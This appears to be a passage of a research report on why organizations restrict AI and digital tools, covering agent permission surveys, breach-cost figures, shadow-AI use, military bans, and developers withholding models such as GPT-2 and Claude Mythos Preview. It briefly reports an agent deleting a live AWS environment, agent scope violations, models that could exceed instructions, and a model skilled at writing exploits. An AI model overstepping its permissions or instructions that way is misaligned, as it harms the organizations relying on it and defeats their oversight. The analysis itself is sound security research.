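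Narrow permissions do not depend on anyone's judgment when an agent acts, but someone has to set them correctly. Axios also describes an incident at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in which a person misconfigured an agent's permissions. The agent deleted and recreated a live environment, causing a 13-hour outage.

### What security staff report

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes good practice in cloud security, published three surveys about AI agents in March and April 2026. A company that sells security products for agents commissioned each of them.

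*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) analyzes the alliance's online survey of 228 IT and security professionals, conducted in January. Aembit paid for the survey and helped write the questions. When asked how they control sensitive or high-impact actions by agents, 59 percent of respondents chose policy restrictions, 53 percent chose human approval, and 39 percent chose an option describing logging and monitoring after the fact. Only 32 percent chose automatic checks while the agent runs.

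Token Security commissioned a second survey on how much agents do alone. The Cloud Security Alliance reported that in 53 percent of organizations, agents handle low-risk tasks by themselves and people review riskier actions. Another 24 percent keep a person involved in most tasks, and 13 percent let agents work fully autonomously. The survey covered 418 IT and security professionals, also in January, according to The Paypers.

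Partial restriction therefore seems to be normal among organizations that use agents. It resembles the version of Choi's model in which a firm shifts toward uses that need little authority. The model also predicts that high-loss firms with weak controls will tighten restrictions as their agents improve, but neither survey covered whether this had happened.

Many organizations also appear to have given agents authority without deliberately deciding to. Baron found that only 18 percent usually give an agent its own permissions. In 23 percent, the agent gets the permissions of whoever makes the request, and in 11 percent it uses a shared account. Just over half of respondents said agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for a person or another system. An agent that uses a senior manager's account can open whatever the manager can, however simple its task.

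In this survey, 53 percent of respondents agreed somewhat and 21 percent agreed strongly that agents often receive more access than necessary. Choi cites the combined 74 percent as the share of organizations that give agents more privileges than they need. But the figure reflects the opinions of people whose job is to manage access risks, and nobody inspected the permissions. Choi does acknowledge that the survey and IBM's breach reports are consistent with the model's premise but don't show that authority rises with capability.

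Other answers suggest that the numbers are rough. In Baron's survey, 18 percent of respondents said their organization used no agents, but only 15 percent said it had none in production, even though the second group should include everyone in the first. The alliance's surveys also disagree about incidents. The one for Token Security found that 65 percent of organizations had an agent-related incident in the past year (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). In the third survey, for the security company Zenity, the figure was 47 percent (Cloud Security Alliance, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*, 2026). The two came out within a week of each other, so the 18-point gap probably reflects who answered and what they took "incident" to mean.

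IBM's 2026 breach report covers a different population, 602 organizations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted the study, and IBM, which sells security software, sponsored and analyzed it. Because every organization studied had a breach, the report can compare breaches but can't show how often they happen.

Few of these organizations had strict rules for AI. Only 38 percent required the IT department to approve AI before deployment, down from 45 percent in the previous report, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI*. About four in ten limited access to their AI systems, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If fear of breaches were making firms in general restrict AI, approval rules should have become more common. The samples differ from year to year, so the fall may be partly chance, but there is no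 sign that firms in general are tightening their rules.

In May 2026, Ponemon surveyed 456 of the same organizations again. Three-quarters said that threats from the most advanced AI models were making them rethink how they deploy agents in their security operations. This is the closest IBM's research comes to covering the withholding of AI, but a firm could answer yes because it plans to use fewer agents or because it plans to use more of them to keep up with attackers.

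### What companies tell investors

Surveys depend on what people choose to tell pollsters. Companies listed in the United States must also describe their main risks in annual filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which give researchers a long record to compare.

*Data as liability* (Kansoy and Huo, 2026) measures how much attention companies gave to data breach risk in about 84,000 of these filings, one per company per year, from 1994 to 2023. It uses text analysis and language models to separate firms that adopt AI from firms that invent it. Adoption was associated with about 5 percent more attention to breach risk than the sample average. When the analysis included both adoption and invention, invention was associated with almost no difference.

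The difference between AI adopters and inventors in how much they discuss breaches remained when Kansoy and Huo accounted for digitization, using a non-AI measure built from the same filings. This suggests that adopters don't discuss breaches more simply because they are more digital. Among adopters, attention to breaches was highest where customers deal with the AI directly. When firms explicitly connected AI with their vulnerability to breaches and gave a direction, they said it increased their exposure in 101 of 103 statements.

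Of the 103 statements, 101 agree, but 103 is a tiny number for 84,000 filings. A firm that thinks AI makes it safer also has little reason to write that in a section about risks. Agreement among the few firms that raised the subject is therefore weak evidence of what the rest believed.

The 5 percent figure comes from comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that did not, and the adopters wrote more about breaches. It therefore doesn't show that firms use AI less because of breach risk. A company that refused AI for fear of a breach would count as a non-adopter. Extra attention to breaches could also lead a firm to spend more on security without changing its AI use. In Choi's model, security spending and AI use are separate decisions, and a filing that mentions breach risk doesn't necessarily reveal either.

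A company's lawyers also have reason to list a risk whether or not managers have acted on it, because the company is in a stronger position if shareholders later sue over a risk it disclosed. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 filings and found that over 43 percent of firms now mention AI risks, many of them in vague, standard language.

The warnings may still reflect a real risk. Jun (2026), in *Disaggregating AI Disclosures*, sorted the AI uses that US-listed companies emphasize in their filings into seven areas and checked which firms later had a breach. Emphasis on customer engagement had the strongest link with later breaches, which matches where Kansoy and Huo found the most concern. However, firms that deal directly with the public tend to hold more personal data, so they would have more breaches to report even without AI.

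### Whether high-loss industries hold back

No published study directly tests Choi's prediction that high-loss firms with weak controls will reduce or level off their use of AI as it improves. Existing surveys don't settle the question either. In the Imprivata survey of health organizations, 28 percent had agents in production, while only 15 percent of respondents across industries told Baron that they had none in production. This gap is consistent with the prediction, but the two surveys asked different people different questions, and "agent" can mean anything from a script that sorts email to a system that rewrites software. Neither survey shows whether breach risk held health organizations back.

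In *Data Risk, Firm Growth and Innovation*, Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes (2024) offer firmer evidence on how industries respond to the threat of a breach, using data on US-listed firms from 2000 to 2022. They scored each firm's data risk by comparing the wording of its annual filing with that of filings by breached companies the year before their breaches. Higher risk reduced productivity and growth at the average firm, but profits and patenting rose at AI-intensive firms, meaning those that hold AI patents or describe their business in similar terms.

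They attribute this to these firms building their own protection, using engineers who also develop products. Amazon's work on storing and sending payment details securely, for example, helped it offer 1-Click ordering. Among AI-intensive firms, those in finance and retail technology responded best to higher risk, and those in health and accommodation responded worst.

Finance and health both have high breach costs, yet they were at opposite ends of Mihet and colleagues' results. Breach cost alone is therefore a poor guide to which industries will hold back on AI, and a firm's ability to build its own defenses may matter as much. This is close to Choi's argument that whether the paradox appears depends on controls. But Mihet and colleagues measured profits and patents, not how widely firms used AI, and their data end before firms could buy today's agents.

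Breach risk is also hard to separate from other reasons for caution. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* found that firms cite legal and competitive concerns most often. The Conference Board, a business research group, counted 41 companies whose filings mention the difficulty of planning AI deployments under changing rules, and another 12 that expect new compliance duties and enforcement. Some of these concerns overlap with breach risk, since losing patient data can lead to a fine, but others, such as a rule barring AI from certain medical decisions, are unrelated.

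To isolate the effect of breach risk, researchers need an event that makes breaches more expensive without changing AI's price, accuracy or legal uses. State laws requiring companies to tell people about leaks of their data come close. States passed these laws in different years, and Kansoy and Huo used that timing in their research, as did Mihet and colleagues. But every US state had such a law by 2018, so the same method won't work for AI agents. Researchers could try a similar comparison if some states greatly increased penalties and others didn't.

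### How many staff use unapproved tools

A firm's restrictions reduce its exposure only as far as staff follow them. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admit to secretly using AI tools their employer has banned, and that some give confidential data to public tools. *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools* (Hale, 2026) also reports two-thirds, but for tools that employers have not approved, which is a wider category because most employers have never ruled on most tools.

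Counting tools instead of people produces a much higher figure. *Almost all AI tools are now running with no oversight from IT* (Cawley, 2026) uses this method, which gives the same weight to an app that one employee tried once as to a chatbot that the whole company uses every day. If staff at a firm use one approved tool for 95 percent of their AI work and 19 unapproved ones for the rest, 95 percent of the firm's AI tools are unapproved, but they account for only 5 percent of its AI use.

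The break-even rule requires the share of AI use that moves to unapproved tools, which surveys of workers don't measure. They count someone who once asked a personal chatbot to shorten an email the same as someone who pastes in customer records every afternoon. Network logs would be better evidence because they can show which accounts people used, how often, and how much they sent. But they miss personal phones, where staff are most likely to use a banned tool.

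Chatbots are the most familiar substitute, and staff may not realize they are using the wrong version. Paterson (2026) argues in *Employees Are Misusing AI tools at Work* that workers don't distinguish between free AI tools and those their company pays for. A company can often negotiate how a supplier stores its data, but that agreement won't cover what an employee types into a personal account with the same supplier. Paterson, who runs the security company Harmonic Security, offers this as an opinion.

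Agents are the more dangerous substitute because they can act. In the alliance's survey for Token Security, 82 percent of organizations had unknown AI agents in their IT systems. Some may be forgotten trials or agents that one department approved without telling another. Still, the figure suggests that a firm can ban OpenClaw without knowing whether anyone is running it. An employee who installs such an agent on a work computer and connects it to company email gives it much of the authority the employer meant to withhold.

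### Whether bans make it worse

Goyal (2026) argues in *Cracking down on shadow AI is making your business less secure* that bans increase risk. This is plausible, because staff who fear punishment are less likely to ask which tools are safe or to report their own leaks, and a security team can't respond to leaks it doesn't know about. But the article is an opinion piece, and showing that bans raise total risk would require evidence of what staff did before and after a ban.

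A survey taken after a firm bans an AI tool can show more staff using banned tools even though fewer people use AI. Suppose 60 percent of a firm's staff use ChatGPT with no rule against it. The firm then bans it, and a third of those users stop. A survey would now show 40 percent of staff using a banned tool, up from zero before the ban, although the number of people using ChatGPT has fallen by a third.

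IBM's figures count slightly against Goyal's argument. Incidents involving staff use of unapproved AI rose from 20 to 43 percent between the 2025 and 2026 reports, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, while the share of organizations requiring IT approval for AI fell. If strict rules were the main cause of unapproved use, the two should have moved together. Staff use of AI probably grew quickly whatever the rules were, and organizations got better at recognizing it after a breach. Bans could still backfire in particular firms.

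### What breaches through unapproved tools cost

The average cost of a breach involving unapproved AI was $5.39 million in IBM's 2026 report, up from $4.63 million a year earlier. SureCloud, a software company, lists the consequences organizations reported: 49 percent lost data, 42 percent had operations disrupted and 21 percent paid regulatory fines.

The $760,000 rise is a change over time, not the difference in cost between breaches involving unapproved AI and other breaches. The average for all breaches in 2026, including those involving unapproved AI, was $4.99 million. If 43 percent of them involved unapproved AI, the rest must have averaged about $4.69 million, so those involving unapproved AI cost roughly 15 percent more.

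IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* leads to a similar figure by a different comparison. High levels of unapproved AI added $670,000 to the average cost of a breach, according to ITPro's *AI breaches aren’t just a scare story any more*. That is about 15 percent of the year's average of $4.44 million in the IBM report.

Neither figure is proof that the tools caused the extra cost. An organization that can't control which AI its staff use probably has other weak controls, which would make any breach more expensive. The word "involving" is also vague, because the data might have leaked through unapproved AI, or investigators might just have found that staff were using it.

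Lopez reports in *Shadow AI-Linked Data Breaches Increase Costs and Insider Incident Losses* that organizations with at least 500 staff lose an average of $19.5 million a year to insider incidents, and that health and pharmaceutical companies lose $28.8 million. These totals cover every kind of insider incident, so they don't measure the cost of a breach through a chatbot.

### Putting these figures into the break-even rule

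The figures above allow a rough estimate of when s · k, the share of use that moves to a substitute times the substitute's relative risk, stays below 1. Suppose that two-thirds of workers ignore a ban, that everyone would have used the banned tool equally, and that a breach through the substitute costs 15 percent more. The table shows how much more likely a breach could be per use of the substitute than per use of the banned tool before the ban did more harm than good.

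| Share of their AI use that these workers move | Share of all use that moves, s | Highest k at which the ban still breaks even | Highest increase in the likelihood of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.67 | 1.5 | 1.3 times |
| Half | 0.33 | 3.0 | 2.6 times |
| A quarter | 0.17 | 6.0 | 5.2 times |

A ban can therefore reduce risk even if most staff break it, provided they do so only now and then. The limits in the table are probably too low, because some of these workers would have used an unapproved tool even without a ban. Only the use that the ban displaces should count toward s.

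The 15 percent figure is the least certain part. It compares breaches involving unapproved AI with other breaches, but k should compare them with breaches of the system the firm withheld. If that system is an agent, and a breach of it would cost twice as much as one through a chatbot, the limit in the first row rises from 1.3 to 3.

The result also depends on which tool the firm bans. When Samsung banned ChatGPT, the obvious substitute was ChatGPT on an employee's own phone. The tool was the same, but Samsung could no longer see what staff were sending, so k was probably a little above 1. A ban like that lowers risk unless nearly all of the use continues. An OpenClaw ban could lower risk further. An employee who runs the agent at home, away from work accounts, exposes almost nothing belonging to the company, so k is close to zero.

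Refusing to provide a tool is most dangerous when the tool is well protected and staff replace it with a poorly protected one. A hospital might reject an assistant that keeps records on the hospital's own servers, and doctors might then paste the same records into free accounts. Those accounts could be 5 or 10 times as risky per use (k = 5 or 10), in which case the refusal would backfire if more than a fifth or a tenth of the use moved to them. Bans on unvetted agents are therefore easier to defend than a refusal to offer staff any AI.

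### Approved alternatives

The usual remedy is to offer staff an approved tool, as Samsung did with Gauss. The reasoning is that people use unapproved AI because it helps them work, so they will switch if their employer provides something as good. If Paterson is right that staff don't notice which version they are using, a firm that buys licenses would also have to block personal accounts on its network or sign staff into the approved tool automatically.

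An approved tool also attracts new use, which adds risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that staff make 100 unapproved uses a week, each three times as risky as a use of the approved tool, for a total of 300 units of risk. The firm introduces the approved tool and half of the unapproved use moves to it, cutting the total to 200. But if staff who had never used AI now add 150 uses of the approved tool a week, the total rises to 350, which is more than before. The firm may still be better off, because the new use also gets work done.

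The surveys can't show whether approved tools reduce the use of unapproved ones, because they don't follow the same staff before and after an employer provides an approved tool. Comparing firms with and without approved tools wouldn't answer the question either. Firms often buy one because their staff already use unapproved tools, so the purchase could wrongly appear to have caused that use. A large employer could find out at little cost by giving the tool to its departments in random order and comparing the network logs of departments that have it with those of departments still waiting.

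## Why armed forces keep capable digital systems at a distance

A networked weapon usually outperforms one that works alone because its crew can act on information from distant sensors and headquarters. It also gives an enemy more to attack. Besides capturing and copying the weapon, which armies have long feared, an enemy can cut its connection, read its traffic, or feed it false information.

The timing of an attack matters more to an army than to a hospital. Criminals attack a hospital whenever they see a chance to make money, so an average yearly loss describes the risk fairly well. A rival state can break into a military network in peacetime, do nothing for years, and shut the network down on the first day of a war. Using less AI could also cause an army to lose a battle, whereas a firm in Choi's model loses only the profit from the AI it gives up.

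### Schneider's capability and vulnerability argument

Schneider (2016) argues in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* that digital technology makes an armed force both more capable and more vulnerable, and that the danger grows as the force comes to depend on it. A digitally independent force, such as Cuba's, hardly uses networks, so it is slow and imprecise but offers hackers few targets. A digitally enabled force, such as Japan's, uses networks but can still fight without them, while a digitally dependent force cannot fight without them. Schneider thought that few states, if any, had become digitally dependent by 2016, but that the United States, Britain and increasingly China were moving toward it.

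One of Schneider's examples is the radar of the SA-3, a Soviet-designed air defense missile. The analog version has an advertised 50 percent chance of destroying its target. A digital upgrade raises that to between 72 and 99 percent and is easier to operate. But an enemy could attack it through its network, its software or its outsourced parts. In 2007 Israeli aircraft flew into Syria and Syrian air defenses didn't react. Later reports suggested that a cyberattack had shut them down.

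The advertised figures give a rough break-even point, though the calculation is not Schneider's. If a successful attack disables the digital radar completely, the analog radar is the better choice once the chance of such an attack exceeds 31 percent on the lower figure, or 49 percent on the higher one. But if the crew can switch to manual control and still destroy half their targets, the digital radar is at least as good however likely an attack is.

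A digitally dependent force lacks that fallback, which is hard to maintain. Crews lose manual skills they don't practice, and they won't switch to manual control if they don't realize the picture on their screen is false. One attack could also disable every radar of the same type at once, which is far worse than losing them one at a time.

Schneider also argues that dependence makes war more likely. A weaker state knows it will lose to a networked opponent unless it cripples the networks first. The stronger state knows this and can't fight well without its networks, so it has a reason to attack first. Schneider compares this with Japan in 1941, when an American oil embargo threatened to immobilize the Japanese navy and helped push Japan into attacking Pearl Harbor.

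Both incentives depend on cyberattacks being likely to work and hard to recover from. In 2016, Schneider assumed that attackers had the advantage but acknowledged that this might change. In a later article, Schneider attributes the danger to dependence on digital systems combined with an adversary's ability to exploit it. Better defenses and practice at fighting without networks would therefore reduce the danger.

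Schneider advises the US military to keep manual backups and accept some loss of digital effectiveness. The US nuclear command system still used floppy disks in 2016, and Schneider notes that its age made it harder to hack. But an old system is not necessarily the result of withholding. By Schneider's account, states have gone without digital technology mostly because they lacked the money or the need, and the United States did not keep its old nuclear equipment for strategic reasons. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports that the United States began a modernization effort in 2017, with over $77 billion for replacing analog systems.

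Network layout also affects the risk. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that routing information through a few central hubs is efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. Complex networks that serve both nuclear and conventional forces make escalation by mistake more likely. Schneider considers the most dangerous attacks to be those that exploit leaders' trust in their data. Spreading functions across many hubs would be a form of containment, though it would reduce speed somewhat.

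### What players did in a war game

Schneider and colleagues tested part of the first-strike argument in a war game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state in conflict with an equal rival over a border region. The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups. The first had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the rival from launching nuclear weapons. The second learned that the rival had such a weapon against them. The third had both the weapon and the vulnerability, and the fourth had neither. Most teams played a mild crisis and then a severe one, in which the rival had invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

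| What the team had | Nuclear forces on alert, mild crisis | Used nuclear weapons, severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

If the groups were about the same size, roughly six teams with only the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, as did roughly three teams with both. The difference between six and three could easily be chance. Chance is much less likely to explain why nine teams with the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons while no team without it did.

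Vulnerable teams did not rush to strike first, which counts against half of Schneider's earlier argument. Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60 percent in the mild crisis and 48 percent in the severe one said the vulnerability made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. The set-up may explain some of this restraint. The researchers told these teams that an attack would cut off their ability to launch, and some players held back because they doubted their weapons would still work. A government that could still use its weapons today but expected to lose them next week might reason differently.

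The evidence was stronger for the other half of the argument, because most teams that had a way into the rival's network used it. In the severe crisis, 82 percent of teams with only the cyber weapon used it, as did 92 percent of those that were also vulnerable. Just over 30 percent of teams without a cyber weapon included one in their plans anyway. However, the players had no live opponent, and only 16 percent described themselves as nuclear experts.

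Some vulnerable teams let junior commanders launch nuclear weapons, or automated the launch, to protect their ability to retaliate. Choi's firm responds to breach exposure by giving AI less to do, but these teams gave machines more authority because they feared losing control of their weapons more than they feared an accident.

### The 2008 ban on removable drives

In October 2008, analysts at the National Security Agency found malicious software called Agent.btz on the US military's networks for secret and top-secret information, which are physically separate from the internet. According to *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011), one likely explanation is that someone in Afghanistan used a thumb drive at an internet cafe and then plugged it into a classified computer. In *Defending a New Domain* (2010), Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, instead places the first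 infection at a base in the Middle East and calls the breach the most significant ever of US military computers. He has also said that officials had not thought anyone could penetrate the classified networks.

In November, US Strategic Command banned thumb drives, memory cards and similar devices throughout the Defense Department. Officers in the field objected because many relied on the drives to download combat imagery and share reports after missions. They had to find other ways to move files.

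After 15 months, Strategic Command again allowed limited use of removable drives. *Military officials ease thumb drive, flash media bans* (Garamone, 2010) reports that staff could use only government-owned drives, for essential missions, on systems with equipment to scan them. Units in Afghanistan and Iraq had priority. Vice Admiral Carl Mauney, the command's deputy commander, expected some units to keep their workarounds because people had trained themselves to manage without drives.

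Route Fifty's *DOD lifts ban on USB drives* (2010) described the ban on USB drives as unpopular and potentially unenforceable. But Strategic Command had not repealed it, according to U.S. Strategic Command's *Federal Times clarification* (2010) in June. The Air Force still prohibited the drives in March, according to Hoggatt (2010), in *Thumb drives, flash media still prohibited on Air Force network*. The U.S. Army's *Ban on USB devices in Army remains for now* said the Army would also keep its ban until units met all the conditions.

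New infections subsided in early 2009, but the ban was only one of several measures. The National Security Agency had found a way to order the malware to shut itself down, and technicians were taking infected computers offline and wiping them. Noah Shachtman, in an article published by Brookings, points out that disabling Windows' autorun feature, a less disruptive measure, can also stop this kind of worm from spreading. He doubts that a foreign intelligence agency would have launched such a weak attack. Officials found no evidence that the malware had sent secrets to anyone.

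The new defenses also didn't prevent someone from copying huge numbers of classified files and giving them to WikiLeaks. In December 2010 the Air Force ordered its staff to stop using CDs, DVDs and drives on the secret network or risk a court-martial, UPI (2010) reported. The general who issued the order conceded that it could delay missions, according to SlashGear's *US Military Force Removable Media Lock-Down To Prevent WikiLeaks Sequel*. Some transfers from classified to unclassified computers continued, but eWeek reported that each one now required two people.

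Replacing thumb drives with discs protects fairly well against a worm that spreads through flash memory, but not against an insider, who can copy files onto either. The substitute's relative risk, k, can therefore be close to 0 for the worm and close to 1 for the insider.

Exceptions further weakened the protection against insiders. By June 2013 the Pentagon had let many people who administer secure networks use flash drives, possibly through thousands of waivers, according to BusinessTech's *Pentagon flash drive ban has exceptions* (2013). Edward Snowden, who had recently copied classified material from the National Security Agency, was a systems administrator for one of its contractors. Whether or not he had a waiver, the exceptions covered people who need drives to update software but can also reach more data than almost anyone else.

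### The Army's order to stop using DJI drones

On August 2, 2017, the U.S. Army ordered units to stop using all drones made by DJI, a Chinese supplier it distrusted, and any system with DJI parts or software. Fortune's *U.S. Army Stops Using Chinese-Made Drones Over Cyber Fears* (2017) reported that troops also had to uninstall DJI's apps and remove batteries and storage media.

The Army gave up useful equipment when it stopped using DJI drones. Its memo, *Discontinue Use of Dajiang Innovation (DJI) Corporation Unmmaned Aircraft Systems* (2017), describes them as the off-the-shelf drones the Army used most. Army engineers had issued more than 300 flight clearances for them to various organizations. The drones were also cheap and easy to buy.

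The Army cited "cyber vulnerabilities" in DJI drones, relying on two studies from May 2017. One, by the Army Research Laboratory, is classified, and the other is a Navy memo that the National Security Archive's *Military Concerns Over Chinese DJI Drones* (2019) made public. The Navy worried that the drones' software could upload images and flight data without the operator's knowledge, and that electromagnetic interference might cause the operator to lose control. In CyberScoop's *Navy letter shows military worried about unknown vulnerabilities in DJI drones*, DJI said it had long since addressed the concerns.

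Atherton (2019) reports in *Official Navy memo on DJI drones noted cheap cost risk* that the Navy also suggested ways to reduce the risk. The Army could have allowed the drones with similar precautions, such as keeping their controllers off the internet. Its reasons for stopping all use may be in the classified study. It may also have doubted that soldiers in the field would follow the precautions every time.

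The military had been using DJI drones to stand in for enemy drones in training. The National Defense Authorization Act for 2020 barred the Pentagon from buying or operating Chinese-made drones but exempted this kind of counter-drone training. In 2020 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, approved five small drones from other manufacturers as substitutes.

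Where units obeyed it, the order closed one route by which footage of American positions could have reached foreign servers. The published documents describe only what could happen, so it is hard to say how much risk the Army removed.

The US military banned thumb drives and cheap drones, which saved time and money but weren't essential for fighting. It has been less willing to give up more important systems. Schneider reports that Navy testers broke into the network that manages maintenance for the F-35 fighter and went undetected. An attack on that network could ground a fleet, but the military kept buying the aircraft. Two bans are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that armed forces give up conveniences more readily than weapons they expect to need.

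### Generative AI on military networks

The US Space Force paused its staff's use of web-based generative AI in September 2023 over data security concerns. The Pentagon has since built its own portal, GenAI.mil, where staff can use commercial models. In June 2026 OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join the portal in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on August 31 after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Grok joined on the same day, and Gemini was already there (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Testing may explain the delay of almost two months, but so might contracts, engineering or an optimistic estimate.

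The Pentagon is not keeping these tools from its staff. Its GenAI.mil portal had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September, officials counted more than 2 million in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). About half a million are "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). The counts may not all measure the same thing, but the department has only about 3 million people.

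The Pentagon allows staff to use ChatGPT and Grok with sensitive but unclassified information, but not with secrets (Cody 2026, *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*). Separate networks contain the risk only if staff keep secret material off the portal that hosts these tools. Cody argues in the same opinion piece that rapid adoption is eroding that discipline. Usage figures can't show whether this is true, but the 2008 infection of military networks happened because someone carried a drive across a similar boundary.

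In October 2026 the Pentagon announced a pilot program that uses AI to help manage classification. Lawrence and Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, report that a department memo blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction" that endangers the mission. Separate networks protect secrets only if documents are labeled correctly. If an AI system marks a secret document as unclassified, staff could put it into GenAI.mil without breaking any rule. People also mislabel documents, so the pilot could reduce such errors or add to them.

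The Pentagon has published less about what AI agents may do. Its best-known limit on machine authority, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons. The directive, which the Pentagon revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It lists enemy cyberattacks, software errors and human mistakes among the causes of failure, so it addresses reliability as well as the risk of a breach. It does not specify which files an office agent may open or change.

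### Restrictions with other causes

In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the company's refusal to allow the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage a system, although the dispute was about terms of use.

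These cases differ in whether better protection would end the restriction. Strategic Command allowed drives again once it had equipment to scan them. No security measure would have settled the argument with Anthropic. Even on a perfectly secure network, human approval of an AI's decisions would be useful if the AI makes mistakes. The DJI case is mixed, because Congress excluded Chinese drones even after the company said it had fixed the problems. By then, distrust of any Chinese supplier probably mattered more than particular flaws.

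### Fear of falling behind

In September 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, rejected calls to slow AI development. "Unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach," he said, as Graham reports. He has a point, because turning down a useful system doesn't stop an army's rivals from adopting it. But an army could end up helping its rivals if it adopts a system before it can protect it. An army can also be cautious without disarming. The digitally enabled force Schneider describes keeps its networks and also practices fighting without them.

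Past delays may also make officials impatient with security reviews. In 2010, Lynn wrote that the Pentagon took an average of 81 months to get a new computer system working after first funding it, while the iPhone took 24 months to develop. Much of the Pentagon's 81 months was unrelated to breaches and could be shortened without weakening protection.

A rival's lead in AI may matter less in a crisis than officials fear. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games held in early 2023 for players with at least ten years of national security experience. The researchers randomly varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI, and this had no observable effect on their strategy. But the games did not cover peacetime budgets, where fear of falling behind is most likely to override caution.

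Recent American evidence points toward wider use of AI, with limits on data replacing bans. The public record probably overstates this shift. The Pentagon announces new tools and user numbers, but a tool it rejects after a classified review may leave no public trace. Outsiders also see little of how it uses AI on secret networks, where a breach would do the most damage. Even less is public about China and Russia. Any armed force has good reason to hide that it rejected a tool, because the decision could show an enemy where it feels vulnerable.

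## AI developers that hold models back

When an AI developer holds back a model, nobody outside the company can legitimately use it, whereas anyone else could still buy DJI drones after the Army gave them up. Withholding a model can therefore protect far more people than an army's or a hospital's refusal to use a product, but it leaves the most capable system with the company's own staff.

### What developers fear, and their options

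Customers could use a newly released model to break into computers or to help design a weapon. The model could exceed its instructions while working for them. Rivals could copy it by training another model on its answers, and spies could steal its weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. Courts could then make the developer pay for some of the damage.

A developer with these worries can delay the model's release instead of abandoning it, and wait until its safeguards improve. It can also choose a gated release, which gives access only to selected users, sell a weakened version that refuses certain requests, or keep the model for internal deployment.

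Delaying a release helps only if the developer or others use the time to prepare. Limiting access to approved organizations reduces the number of people who could misuse the model, but an intruder might still reach it through those organizations' staff or computers. The safety of a weakened version depends on how well the filter that weakens it works. Keeping the model for internal use prevents misuse by customers, but not theft of the model or unauthorized actions by it.

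### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, in February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI published only the smallest version, about a twelfth of that size, because it worried that people would use the full model to impersonate others online or mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released intermediate versions in May and August and the full model on November 5, almost nine months after the announcement.

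On August 20, OpenAI wrote that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had yet published a model as large as the full version. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, published one that size. They estimated that it cost about $50,000 to train. OpenAI withheld its own full model for another 75 days, while anyone could download a close substitute. It said it wanted to complete its release schedule as a test case for developers of later models.

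OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of GPT-2 being misused. Its detector recognized about 95 percent of the full model's text, a rate OpenAI considered too low to rely on without other checks. The lack of strong evidence of misuse doesn't show whether the delay was necessary, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, or the delay may have given researchers time to prepare for it.

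OpenAI had good reason to be careful about timing because it was publishing the model's weights, which a developer can't take back once people have downloaded them. The Claude models that Anthropic sells today run on computers that it or its partners control, so Anthropic can withdraw them after release. A mistaken release would therefore do less harm than OpenAI's would have in 2019, unless the damage happens quickly.

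### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding and attacking flaws in software. According to *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, the model found thousands of severe flaws in internal tests, and 99 percent of them had no fix yet. It also succeeded 72 percent of the time at producing an exploit (a program that attacks through a flaw) for the Firefox browser, compared with less than 1 percent for Anthropic's previous model.

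About 50 organizations received access. Eleven of them, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, coordinated their work through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers can use them. Anthropic donated $100 million in credits to pay for the access.

This delay had a clearer purpose than the one for GPT-2. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone, attackers could have used it to search for the same flaws while nearly all of them were still unfixed. Anthropic and its partners could also measure their progress by counting the flaws fixed, whereas OpenAI had no comparable measure of how ready the public was for fake text.

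Restricting the release to selected organizations still left a risk that one of them would let an outsider in. In a hypothetical case where each of 50 organizations has an independent 2 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. Unauthorized users reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview. This kind of breach is much less serious than theft of the weights, because the intruder can use the model only until the developer notices and closes the account. But a few days of access may be enough to find flaws in a particular target.

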